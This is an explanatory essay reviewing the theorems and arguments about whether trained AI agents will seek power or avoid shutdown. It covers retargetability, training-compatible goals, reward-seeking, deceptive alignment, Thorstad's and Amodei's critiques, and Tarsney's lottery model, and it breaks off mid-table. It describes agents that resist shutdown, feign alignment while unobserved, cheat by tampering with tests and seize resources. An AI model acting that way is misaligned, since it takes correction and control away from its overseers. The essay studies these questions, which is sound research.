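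Turner and Tadepalli first imagine an ideal planner that considers every screen it could reach after 1,000 steps and picks the one with the highest reward. Far more of these screens require leaving the room than staying in it, because leaving gives access to new places, scores and collections of items. Let n be the ratio of the first group to the second, rounded down. They prove in an appendix that the planner leaves for at least n times as many permutations of the rewards as it stays for. Nobody could run such a planner by brute force, because five possible actions at each of 1,000 steps make about 10⁶⁹⁹ sequences.

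A practical algorithm has to explore to learn what its environment contains. Suppose the designers reward the agent for each item it holds at the end, with 5 points for a sword, 2 for a key and so on, and try to redirect it by changing these values. DQN, a 2015 algorithm that learned to play many Atari games, does not leave the first room under any such reward. Because it never reaches a sword in another room, the sword's value cannot affect its training, and no choice of values can retarget it to leave. Go-Explore, published in 2021, is much better at exploring and at remembering how to return to what it has found, so changing the values can change which items it fetches.

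Turner and Tadepalli also work through an intermediate case, an algorithm that can explore three more rooms. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with nothing or with a key. If it explores the others, it can also finish with a sword, or with both. Suppose every item has a different positive value and the trained agent stays in the first room. Then the key must be worth more than the sword, because otherwise the agent would have left to get the sword. Swapping the two values would therefore make it leave. The example is a little odd, because a sword and a key together are always worth more than a key alone, so an agent that had learned to finish with both would leave whatever the values were.

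Turner and Tadepalli call their analysis of the game semi-formal and say that algorithms like Go-Explore are "probably" good at exploring under such rewards, so none of this is a theorem about DQN or Go-Explore.

What the designers can redirect also matters. Suppose an agent has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If its decision procedure is retargetable only over the immediate move, the agent tends to choose one of the other four and die, whereas if the procedure is retargetable over where the agent eventually ends up, it tends to climb down. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over moves less worrying, but also less useful in practice, since people want agents that achieve results.

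### A threshold of ability

The paper's claim about timing follows the same reasoning as its contrast between DQN and Go-Explore. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli wrote that training an agent to complete a task was not yet dangerous, because the agent would be unable to complete it by staying on against its designers' wishes. Optimal policies already tended towards self-preservation, but the reinforcement learning agents of the day could not "learn such complex action sequences *at all*". They expected trained agents to tend to seek power in the real world once training reached "a certain level".

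This argument depends on several steps that Theorem 3.6 does not prove. One is that better training methods are more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli reason that a useful method has to work for many tasks, so changing the reward has to change what the agent achieves, but they call the general claim speculation. They also speculate that highly capable trained agents may pursue goals of their own, and that different rewards would instil different goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would presumably change that person's priorities. It is also speculation that unaligned agents of this kind would take power from humanity. If all these steps hold, the theorem implies that most settings of the reward function would produce agents that tend to seek power.

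Another of the paper's examples, the video game Montezuma's Revenge, points to a weakness in the argument. Any reasonable algorithm learns to stay in the starting state if that earns the only reward, whereas it takes a good enough algorithm to learn to win if the designers move the reward to the end of the game. Turner and Tadepalli use this to show that retargetability requires ability. But the good algorithm still stays put when that earns the reward, so better training also makes it easier to produce agents that don't seek power, provided the designers know how to specify this. Turner and Tadepalli accept that an AI aligned with human interests would not be a concern, even if it kept itself running, although they add that nobody yet understands how to align highly intelligent agents.

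The claim can serve as a forecast without a date because it ties the danger to what training can achieve, and researchers can look for evidence of that. But Turner and Tadepalli don't say how anyone would recognise the "certain level", and there is unlikely to be a single level that covers every way of avoiding shutdown. DQN could play many Atari games but could not get out of one room in Montezuma's Revenge. Similarly, an agent might be able to disable a script that was about to stop it but not know how to keep a data centre's operators from cutting the power.

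### Goals that fit the training

Even a perfectly retargetable training process can produce an agent whose goal differs from the reward. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote that reward modifies the network during training but doesn't ensure that the agent will keep pursuing reward in unfamiliar situations. Turner and colleagues also noted in 2021 that some reward functions are more likely than others to occur in practice.

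*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) narrows the set of goals to those compatible with the agent's training. It assumes that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one the designers used. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, designers reward an agent for reaching a coin, which in training is always at the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end are therefore both compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

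Suppose the agent now meets a situation it never saw in training, in which it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down takes it to a final state that earns a reward once. If it carries on, it can reach other unfamiliar states, some of which it can return to repeatedly. Krakovna and Kramar take a goal that favours shutdown and swap the reward for the shutdown state with the reward for one of these recurring states. The agent never visited either state in training, so they argue that the new goal fits the training just as well as the old one.

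The swap changes the agent's choice if it can visit the recurring state often enough. Let V be the expected number of visits, with later ones discounted:

$$V=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{1}(s_t=s_{\text{rec}})\right]$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 when the agent is in the recurring state at step t and 0 otherwise. If the agent arrives at the first step and stays there, V = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 12 and the recurring state has a reward of 1. Shutting down is better, because it is worth 12 and staying on is worth 10. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 1 and staying on is worth 120.

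The swap works whenever V is greater than 1 and the rewards are not negative. More states qualify when the agent is more patient (higher γ). If the agent needs k steps to reach a state and can then stay there, V = γᵏ⁻¹/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5, only states one step away qualify. The limit rises to 22 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. If n recurring states qualify, Theorem 3.6 applies with n permutations, and at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. For nine such states, this is at least 90 per cent.

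Krakovna and Kramar turn this share of goals into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. This assumption is the most doubtful step. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are simple rules that a network might plausibly learn. The compatible set also contains countless reward functions that assign arbitrary rewards to unfamiliar states, and there is no evident reason for a network to learn those as often. If training favours simple goals, or goals related to what the designers rewarded, the share of agents that avoid shutdown could be higher than n/(n + 1) or much lower.

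The result also depends on the other assumptions. For instance, if the reward for staying on is negative, the swap may not change which option is better. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of −3 once and the recurring state gives −1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, shutdown is better, with a total discounted reward of −3 against −10. After the swap, its advantage is larger, at −1 against −30. The result also requires shutdown to give its reward only once. In the 2021 model, an agent that is shut down keeps receiving the shutdown reward at every step, and the swap can then fail for a state that takes time to reach.

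Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent cannot get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The proof appears to need the reverse condition too, that the agent could not have reached the unfamiliar states during training. Suppose it could have reached them but never did. If the swapped goal gave a large reward to a recurring state among them, the agent should have gone there to collect it, so that goal would no longer be compatible with the training. The argument is safest when the unfamiliar states were out of reach during training and became available later, for example because the developers gave the agent new tools.

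Krakovna and Kramar list most of their assumptions and invite others to relax them. Their result goes further than Turner and Tadepalli's in one respect, since the agent's goal need not be the reward its designers chose. But they return to assuming that the agent acts optimally for whatever goal it has, even in situations it has never seen. Neither paper proves that an imperfect agent with an unintended goal would avoid shutdown.

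### When the new situation is only slightly different

Moving the coin in CoinRun is a large change from an agent's point of view. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) studied small changes. They investigated whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one MDP would still do so in a similar MDP.

"Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents" examines whether an agent that shuts down in one environment would also shut down in a similar one, and proves that it would in two kinds of case. The first covers policies that are close to optimal. Using a measure of distance between Markov decision processes, which model the agent's environment, the paper shows that a small enough change does not make the agent take longer to shut down. The second covers policies that meet certain constraints, which the paper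 argues hold for various models, including language models. For these policies, it proves a limit on how fast the probability of not shutting down can rise as the environment changes. The paper also identifies natural cases with no such stability, in which an arbitrarily small change can produce a policy that never shuts down.

An agent could be that fragile if shutting down and staying on are worth almost the same to it. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 for shutting down is worth the same as a reward of 1 at every step for staying on. An optimal agent that breaks the tie in favour of shutdown seems safe, but it would never shut down if the reward for staying on rose to 1.001. If shutdown is worth 12 instead, the reward for staying on has to rise by more than 20 per cent before the agent changes its choice. So a test that shows only that an agent shut down leaves out how close it came to staying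 on.

These results are compatible with Krakovna and Kramar's because the two papers deal with different amounts of change. To rely on a safety test, a developer would need to know how much the deployed system's circumstances will differ from the test's, which is hard to measure for an agent that works on the open internet.

### Which traits spread during training?

Some researchers try to work out which tendencies training will make more common, instead of counting goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes that a pattern of thinking becomes more common to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training reinforces, and that its final frequency also depends on how likely it was to begin with. In this model, a "motivation" is a way of predicting what an AI will do, and need not correspond to a mechanism inside the AI that looks like one.

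*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026) formalises this kind of reasoning in a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. If researchers can tell which pressure makes an unwanted trait spread, they can try to change that part of the training. The lead author, Teun van der Weij, is at Apollo, an AI safety organisation, and his co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They tested the framework on several training set-ups and models.

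It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A rough calculation makes this plausible. Suppose a developer has enough computing for 1,000 practice attempts. With 10 tasks, the agent gets 100 attempts at each, which may be enough to learn a separate trick for every task. With 500 tasks, it gets only two attempts at each. In both cases, all 1,000 attempts reinforce a habit that helps on every task.

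*Physics of RL*, a separate and earlier post on the forum LessWrong, explores a similar idea in a toy model. It defines a reward-seeker loosely as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts accordingly. On any one task, the model's expected reward is

$$J = p\,r + (1-p)\,\ell$$

where p is the probability that an attempt involves reward-seeking, r is the average reward when it does, and ℓ is the average when it does not. A small increase in p raises J only if r is greater than ℓ, so training pushes reward-seeking up only while it does better than the alternative. But the alternative improves as well. If p starts at 0.001, then 999 attempts in 1,000 give the model practice at doing the task without thinking about reward, and ℓ may catch up with r before reward-seeking has had time to spread.

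When practice on one task carries over to others, the number of different training environments affects whether reward-seeking or task-specific skills win out. In the main example in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking carries over well and task-specific skills barely do, so reward-seeking wins once there are enough environments. *Physics of RL* finds that making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start raises the number of environments needed by a roughly constant factor. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed from one another gave a similar pattern, assuming that reward-seeking helped on average and carried over at least as well as task-specific skills.

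The post describes several of its assumptions as strong and unrealistic, including the assumption that every attempt either involves reward-seeking or doesn't. A commenter added that plenty of skills, such as arithmetic, generalise without being suspect. Varied training should also favour ordinary competence, which limits what follows from the prediction about such training. Whether it favours reward-seeking depends on whether thinking about reward works better than being good at many things.

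Early evidence is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader and its users or developers wanted different things, and found that later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seekers, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the original result.

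Seeking reward also differs from seeking power. *Physics of RL* says that much of its analysis could apply to instrumental power-seeking too, if seeking power helps on a large enough share of the training tasks. The older theorems give some reason to expect that it would. But an agent that never gets the chance to prevent its shutdown in training earns no extra reward for doing so. It would do so later only because of some more general habit that did earn reward.

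For trained systems, then, the work on selection comes closer to replacing the counting arguments than to confirming them. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework could replace the assumption that every compatible goal is equally likely with measurements of how often a trait appears at each stage of training. Developers could use those measurements during training to see whether a tendency to avoid shutdown is growing before they give the model the access to act on it. The framework does not test whether most reward functions favour survival, and its results would not affect the proofs about optimal policies.

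## Do these results say anything about the AI systems that companies train?

A company that builds a chatbot or a coding agent usually starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of human writing. The company then adjusts the network with reinforcement learning. In one version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds they prefer. Companies also reward models for finishing tasks, such as fixing a program so that it passes its tests. The developers never assign a number to every state of the world, and they don't expect an optimal policy. Several critics of the theorems, eventually including Turner himself, have argued that the results therefore reveal little about such systems.

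### Optimal policies and skill

The AI researcher Richard Ngo told Turner in forum comments that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. The optimal policy for a human being, for example, would be the best possible arrangement of neurons for leaving descendants. A person with that arrangement would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but this doesn't help anyone predict what real people do. Ngo thought an optimal policy for anything like the real world was just as remote, because finding it would take infinite computing power. In a small MDP, an optimal policy is a table listing the best action in each state, which Ngo compared to a cheat sheet. A student with a complete answer sheet gets the same marks as one who knows the subject, but you can't learn much from the sheet about how the knowledgeable student thinks.

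Turner defended the theorems as a first approximation. He compared them to the physicists' joke about treating a cow as a sphere, and thought it better to start with the sphere and add the differences that matter than to refuse to model cows. Ngo replied that this sphere had infinite mass, so a model that seemed to predict that the cow would roll downhill really predicted that it would swallow the hill. Turner also pointed out that some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy, but he conceded that the proofs cover algorithms that store a separate entry for each state, which nobody uses for serious tasks.

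Turner had a better argument that doesn't rely on optimality. If you play chess against Garry Kasparov, you can be sure he won't let you checkmate him in two moves, even though you can't predict his opening. Likewise, if people can see that staying on would serve a given goal better than shutting down, a more capable agent with that goal should see it too. This seems right, but it assumes that the agent has a goal of that kind and plans towards it. Ngo also questioned this assumption, because neural networks might turn out to be good at learning rules of conduct and bad at learning to plan. Agents trained on almost any reward function could then do well without reasoning that they need to survive.

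Turner later added a note to the exchange, writing that Ngo had been "very right" and that disagreeing had been a serious error, which made his own work much less useful. He kept a narrower claim, that the theorems have interesting implications for "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology". If a trained network contains a planner that represents possible outcomes, scores them and picks the plan with the best-scoring outcome, the counting applies to those scores rather than to the developers' reward function. For example, if 99 of the 100 outcomes the planner considers require it to keep running, most ways of shuffling the scores favour keeping running.

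Turner and Tadepalli partly answer Ngo's point about optimality by extending the results to imperfect decision procedures. They don't answer the objection about goals, because researchers would still have to find out whether trained networks contain such procedures and where the scores those procedures use come from.

### Reward and goals

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, published under the name TurnTrout, discusses a common family of training methods that score a model's attempts and then adjust the network to make the decisions behind high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward determines how each attempt changes the network, but the network doesn't have to represent the reward or have it as a goal.

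Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Just before each press, the robot's network is recognising trash, grasping it and looking for the bin, so training strengthens those computations. The robot may later find out what the button does, but Turner asks why it would want to press it, since doing so would train it to press buttons and less trash would end up in the bin. He reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers reward without a finished task to a finished task without reward, and he did not expect training to produce one by default.

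Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce agents that want reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that try to maximise it. Selection for reward also favours agents that pursue anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal of every training maze is the only red object in it, training favours agents that like red things as strongly as it favours agents that like reward.

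This matters for the theorems because they count reward functions according to which policy is optimal for each. If trained systems don't pursue their reward functions, that isn't a count of the goals those systems have. But the essay still relies on instrumental convergence. The trash robot leaves the button alone because pressing it would change the robot's present goal, and Turner expects agents with most other goals to avoid such changes too. In a footnote he quotes the researcher Quintin Pope, who thought the robot would probably want control of the button, if only to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it would not endorse, and called this convergent power-seeking. So the essay gives reason to doubt that a trained machine would be obsessed with its reward, but Omohundro's argument still applies to any system that learns some other goal and plans towards it.

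Turner has since withdrawn part of his case. In 2022 he reasoned that an agent early in training knows nothing about reward and so was unlikely to come to seek it, but language models learn about reward in pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. In a later essay, again as TurnTrout, he considers reward optimisation more likely than he did before, partly because pretraining text describes clever AIs as always wanting reward, and models may act out the stereotype. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce models that optimise for reward. That prediction would fail only if a model chose reward over a finished task more than 70 per cent of the time, across many kinds of task, without instructions or examples that taught it to, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

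Models that cheat on coding tasks don't meet this test. A model may write the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem, but Turner classes this as finding an unintended solution. A commenter on *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* thought this distinction might not make reinforcement learning much safer, because models may increasingly have the goal to "solve the task". That task would be closer to what training rewarded than to what people intended, and could include tampering with the tests.

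The experiment in which later versions of o3 sided more with their grader doesn't settle Turner's prediction either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adapts to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval only to avoid being modified. In the second case, it would resemble Omohundro's chess robot more than Turner's reward optimizer.

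### Why a count of functions is not a probability

Turner went further in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a 2024 essay he also published as TurnTrout. He mainly attacked a counting argument about "schemers", systems that pretend to share people's aims while planning to gain power. According to that argument, a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still behave well in training, while an honest system needs a fairly specific goal. The argument concludes that there are more possible schemers than honest systems, so training will probably produce a schemer.

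Turner answers with a parallel from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Since there are 19,999 possible sums, the number of functions that fit all 992 examples has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of these functions would get only about one in 20,000 of the remaining pairs right. By the logic of the counting argument, the network should have failed on new pairs, yet networks trained this way do learn to add.

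Turner applied the lesson to his own work, calling himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and citing the 2021 and 2022 papers. This is a little harsh on the papers, since the addition example doesn't affect their proofs. The mistake is to infer "training will probably produce this" from "most functions do this". Krakovna and Kramar made that inference when they assumed that training picks uniformly from the compatible goals.

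Evan Hubinger, who has argued that deceptive systems are likely, agreed that counting functions is invalid but said he had always counted something else, such as settings of a network's parameters. Many settings can produce the same behaviour, and a behaviour that more settings produce may be easier for training to find. Turner mentions some evidence that this sort of count predicts what training finds. A sound counting argument for scheming may therefore be possible, but no one has made one yet, and Turner points out that nobody, including Hubinger, claims to understand the space of parameters well enough to do the count.

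The essay covers systems made by pretraining and light RLHF, and Turner explicitly sets aside training meant to make a system autonomous. In the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a reader asked about training a model for a very long time on tasks that reward results, until it learns to pursue outcomes in many kinds of situations. Turner agreed that such training might be a serious mistake. "You train for agency, you might well get agency," he wrote, though he did not think it would lead to disaster by default. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train models to work as agents, so the essay does not cover much of current AI development.

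Turner also listed the risks he did accept. People might build agents out of AI models and instruct them to carry out large projects, or competition might push firms to automate their decisions. States might misuse AI. Power and wealth might concentrate in opaque automated systems and in the hands of their owners. None of these risks depends on what most possible goals would favour. He thought it reasonable to have rules that would trigger decisive countermeasures if autonomous power-seeking were observed, but not to legislate as if such power-seeking were probable.

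### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad argues that even if the theorems applied to real systems, they would not establish what the argument for catastrophe requires. That argument depends on what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue something to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. This is much stronger than the claim that power is useful. Nearly everyone wants some money or influence, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because they fear failing and partly because most people don't find the prospect appealing.

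The degree of misalignment matters for the same reason. A system that gave slightly too much weight to whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would worry about it. A system would threaten humanity only if it gave far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed that harm.

Thorstad's first objection is that Turner and colleagues' theorems support a different premise, that an agent will avoid shutdown. This helps answer someone who says we could simply switch off a machine that tried to take over, but it doesn't show that machines will try. Turner and colleagues measure power as the ability to achieve goals in general, and an agent could seek that in order to save whales. An agent also need not disempower people to keep its options open. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's point that disempowering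 people might close off options, because it leaves fewer other agents to deal with.

A defender can reply that Thorstad puts the steps in the wrong order. An agent needn't start out wanting to disempower anyone. It might have a harmless goal and act against people because it expects them to switch it off before it finishes. A system that nobody can switch off already has some power over humans. Thorstad accepts that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary for avoiding shutdown. Whether it is necessary depends on who is trying to shut the agent down. An agent opposed only by one office's staff might just need to lock a door, while one that governments were determined to stop would need vastly more power and the ability to get it. The theorems don't cover this, so Thorstad is right that they leave a gap, but the gap concerns the agent's circumstances as well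 as its motives.

The next challenge, the Dreamland Problem, replaces the single off state in the eight-state world with a large network of states. From any state in Dreamland the agent can move to any other in one step, but it can never leave. If the network is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by Turner and colleagues' own theorem, going there is optimal for most reward functions. With 97 dream states and rewards drawn independently from a uniform distribution, an agent that maximises its average reward would choose Dreamland in about 97 per cent of cases. If each dream state stands for something harmless, such as counting a different number of sheep, most agents will count sheep for ever.

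Thorstad thinks defenders can respond in two ways, each of which creates a problem for them. If they accept the result, the danger can easily be fixed by telling agents about Dreamland. If they say that a sensible agent would see all the dream states as much the same, they give up the counting that made shutdown look unattractive, because that counting also treated every state as a separate thing to value.

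The objection to the counting is more convincing than the easy fix. An agent that wants to cure a disease has no use for Dreamland, no matter how many sheep it could count there. Developers who could make it care about sheep could presumably make it willing to shut down instead. But to explain why the agent ignores Dreamland, a defender has to say which differences between states a real agent would care about, and the theorems don't provide that. The same problem arose when Turner conceded that Pac-Man's tendency to survive would vanish if every game ended on the same screen.

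Thorstad's last challenge starts from an agent in the original eight-state world. Listing the states as off, start, left doorway, Left 1, Left 2, right doorway, Right 1 and Right 2, the agent's values are

$$(3,0,0,2,2,0,1,1).$$

The agent goes straight to off. Swapping the 3 with the last 1 gives (1,0,0,2,2,0,1,3), and the agent goes right. Swapping the 3 with the first 2 gives (2,0,0,3,2,0,1,1), and it goes left. These eight numbers have 1,680 distinct arrangements. Off is the single best choice in 321 of them, or 19 per cent, for an agent that maximises its average reward.

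Thorstad doesn't dispute that most rearrangements of an agent's values favour avoiding shutdown, but calls them "motivationally inert" because an agent acts on the values it has. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces someone who would rather rob her, but it doesn't show that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates more wicked rearrangements without making any of them more likely.

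Turner found the same weakness in counting functions. A defender can reply that the count is about developers who don't know what values their training will produce and can't rule out the bad arrangements, rather than about an agent whose values we know. That worry is reasonable, but turning it into a probability requires evidence about training. Thorstad's 2024 paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, similarly argues that a theorem that assumes nothing about how designers choose a reward function can show at most that they ought to use some judgement.

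Thorstad's argument also needs evidence about training. The argument is that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. As an illustration, Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can understand what people would object to, but a system that understood the objection and didn't care about it could give the same answer.

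### How training could teach power-seeking

Ngo had told Turner to stop thinking about optimal policies, and later co-wrote a case for concern that doesn't need them. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) imagine a much more capable system built with today's methods, pretraining followed by RLHF on a wide range of computer tasks. They cite the power-seeking theorems in support of instrumental convergence, but most of their argument is about what training would reinforce.

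Their argument begins with faulty rewards. In one experiment, people watched a simulated claw through a camera and rewarded it when it seemed to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to grasp the ball. A system that knows how people train and check it could misbehave only where it predicts that nobody will notice. Penalising the misbehaviour that people catch may then teach the system to misbehave more subtly.

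The next step is that systems come to plan towards goals of their own. Ngo and colleagues say a system does this if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. They expect it to learn goals that consistently go along with reward, which needn't be the intended ones. For instance, an agent that practises running a shop, managing a research project and developing software will often do better with more money, computing time or access to files. Training could therefore reinforce a habit of acquiring such resources, which the agent might carry over to new situations. Such an agent would seek power even though it was far from optimal and nobody had given it a random reward function.

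Once a system has a long-term goal and understands its situation, training may also fail to remove the goal. Suppose a system wants to pursue its own project, but its developers reward it for answering customers. If it cares only about the next few minutes, it will work on the project and score badly, and training will change it. But if it plans months ahead, it has reason to answer customers well now and return to the project later, because good answers make its developers more likely to trust and deploy it and less likely to alter its goal. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

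They also have an answer to Thorstad's point about moral understanding. Training adjusts the network towards whatever scores well, rather than letting the model choose its own goals, and a network can score well by knowing what people want without wanting it too. They allow that a system might learn good goals alongside bad ones, and that the good ones might prevent serious misbehaviour. But a system very good at finding ways to make money might also find plans that are honest by its own slightly distorted standard but dishonest by ours.

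Ngo and colleagues describe their approach as "pre-formal", and several steps in their argument are conjectures. Deceptive alignment, for example, requires a system to acquire a long-term goal and a good understanding of its training before the training has removed the goal, and they do not show that this order of events is likely. Their argument does depend on things that researchers can look for, though, such as whether models plan towards outcomes and whether they behave differently when they believe nobody is checking. Researchers cannot use the theorems to examine a particular model in a comparable way.

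### Messy models and the question of timing

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, criticised a version of this argument. In his account, pessimists expect a model trained on many different tasks to learn that power helps with nearly all of them, and then to seek power in the real world at people's expense. Amodei thinks they mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He writes that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often a neat story about training turns out to be wrong.

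Amodei mainly objects to the hidden assumption that a model pursues a single, coherent, narrow goal and cares only about consequences. Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far messier. A model picks up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters, which Amodei calls personas, from human writing. He believes that later training mostly selects among these personas, more than it gives the model a new goal. Training can also teach the model how to go about a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone. For example, a coding model that has learned how good programmers behave doesn't have to consider seizing a data centre to finish its program.

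This makes Amodei doubt the standard story, but he is still worried. He thinks a model might learn to rebel from science fiction, or conclude that humanity deserves extinction for how it treats animals. It might even have a power-hungry personality without having reasoned that it should seek power. He rejects the idea that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", but considers it a real risk. In a footnote, he adds that the standard story's other assumptions should make people less worried about that story and more worried about behaviour nobody has anticipated.

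Critics replied that Amodei had misdescribed their position. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a response from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is extremely dangerous. Yudkowsky says that the number of goals is irrelevant. He says writers use the example of a machine whose only goal is making paperclips because it is easy to explain, and that a machine with the goals of making paperclips, staples and a hundred other things would behave the same way. He is right about the number, since a coffee robot that must also deliver the post has two reasons to stay on instead of one. But what the goals are still matters, because a modest penalty for locking its switch was enough to change the coffee robot's choice. Yudkowsky also assumes that the machine adds up its goals and picks the best total, and Amodei doubts that models work this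 way.

Zvi Mowshowitz addresses that doubt by arguing that even a system guided by virtues or rules would usually find it good to become more powerful. He accepts "psychologically complex" as a fair description of current models. But he sees the complexity as a way of coping with limitations, and expects it to disappear as the limitations do, so that a sufficiently advanced system acts more or less optimally. He thinks the same happens to people who become advanced enough in a particular field.

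In a forum discussion of Amodei's essay, another critic argued that current systems show little convergent power-seeking and are not very powerful, and that these two facts are connected. In the critic's view, a system that never developed such tendencies would not be powerful enough for the most ambitious things people want from it. The critic added that even if one developer built a capable system without them, someone else could build a stronger one with them.

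A participant who defended Amodei asked the critic to picture a very capable programming agent that understands why taking over the world might help it finish its software. It just writes the software, because training has shaped it to write code rather than to maximise the probability that the code exists. People can likewise find no fault in an argument for seizing power and feel no inclination to act on it. The defender admitted that humans also reason from goals to means when they have to, as they did to reach the Moon. But experts in established fields often see the right move without calculating, which is a problem for Mowshowitz's comparison.

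Mowshowitz and the forum critic both concede that the theory describes present systems poorly, but predict that it will describe later ones better. To turn this into a forecast, they would have to say how capable a system must become before calculation overrides its scruples and habits, and when developers will build one. Otherwise, they can dismiss every well-behaved model as not yet powerful enough. Amodei's evidence may not hold for later systems either, since it comes from models much weaker than the ones he is worried about. He expects hidden flaws in training to be especially likely to emerge when systems become more powerful than humans, because they will then be able to do much more. Researchers could begin to test the disagreement now by comparing successive models to see whether the more capable ones sacrifice their other commitments for results more readily.

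## What must be true of a system before seeking power makes sense for it?

The theorems mostly compare actions that take no effort and always work, such as walking through a doorway to reach the options behind it. Trying to gain power in the real world takes effort and can fail, and an agent that is already doing well could end up worse off by trying. Whether the attempt makes sense therefore depends on the agent's alternatives as well as its goals.

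### Power as a choice of lotteries

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, drops the assumption that rewards arrive step by step. Its agent moves through a decision tree, which branches at each choice or chance event, until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. A utility function gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1, and the agent follows the strategy with the highest expected utility. Each strategy gives a *lottery*, a list of probabilities for the outcomes. An agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

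In the simplest case, position A offers every lottery that position B offers, plus some others. Tarsney proves that an agent with a random utility function is then more likely to choose A than B. "Random" here means that the distribution favours no outcome over any other and allows every pattern of utilities except indifference to everything. The agent can do at A whatever it would have done at B, and for some utility functions one of the extra lotteries is better. Survival fits this case fairly well, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually get nearly the same one by doing nothing. Free information fits too, since the agent can always ignore it.

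The result is stronger if A's lotteries extend beyond B's in every direction. A then offers a lottery that improves on the best one at B by moving a little more probability to an outcome the agent prefers. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others chooses A, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. More money or computing power might have this effect if it improved the agent's chances at anything it tried. In the simpler case, an agent may have no use for the extra lotteries, so it won't accept any risk to get them.

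Real choices rarely fit either case, because nearly every action closes off something. Tarsney therefore also compares sets of lotteries after swapping outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues did with states. This ranks more positions but predicts less. Suppose one position gives outcomes X, Y and Z fixed probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Another offers a choice of two lotteries, the first with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the second with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping X and Y turns the fixed lottery into the first of these, so the position with the choice counts as more powerful. But an agent that prefers X to Y takes the fixed lottery, one that prefers Y takes the choice, and an agent with random preferences is equally likely to prefer either. The second lottery doesn't change these odds, because it only helps agents that would have chosen that position without it.

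### Removing an outcome or boosting one

Three outcomes are enough to show why, as Tarsney proves, no ranking by power can both cover every option and predict what random agents choose. In one position, the agent can remove any one outcome, which leaves the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. In the other, it can boost any one outcome to 3/5, which leaves the other two with 1/5 each. The expected utilities for two kinds of agent are:

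| Agent | Removing an outcome | Boosting an outcome |
|---|---|---|
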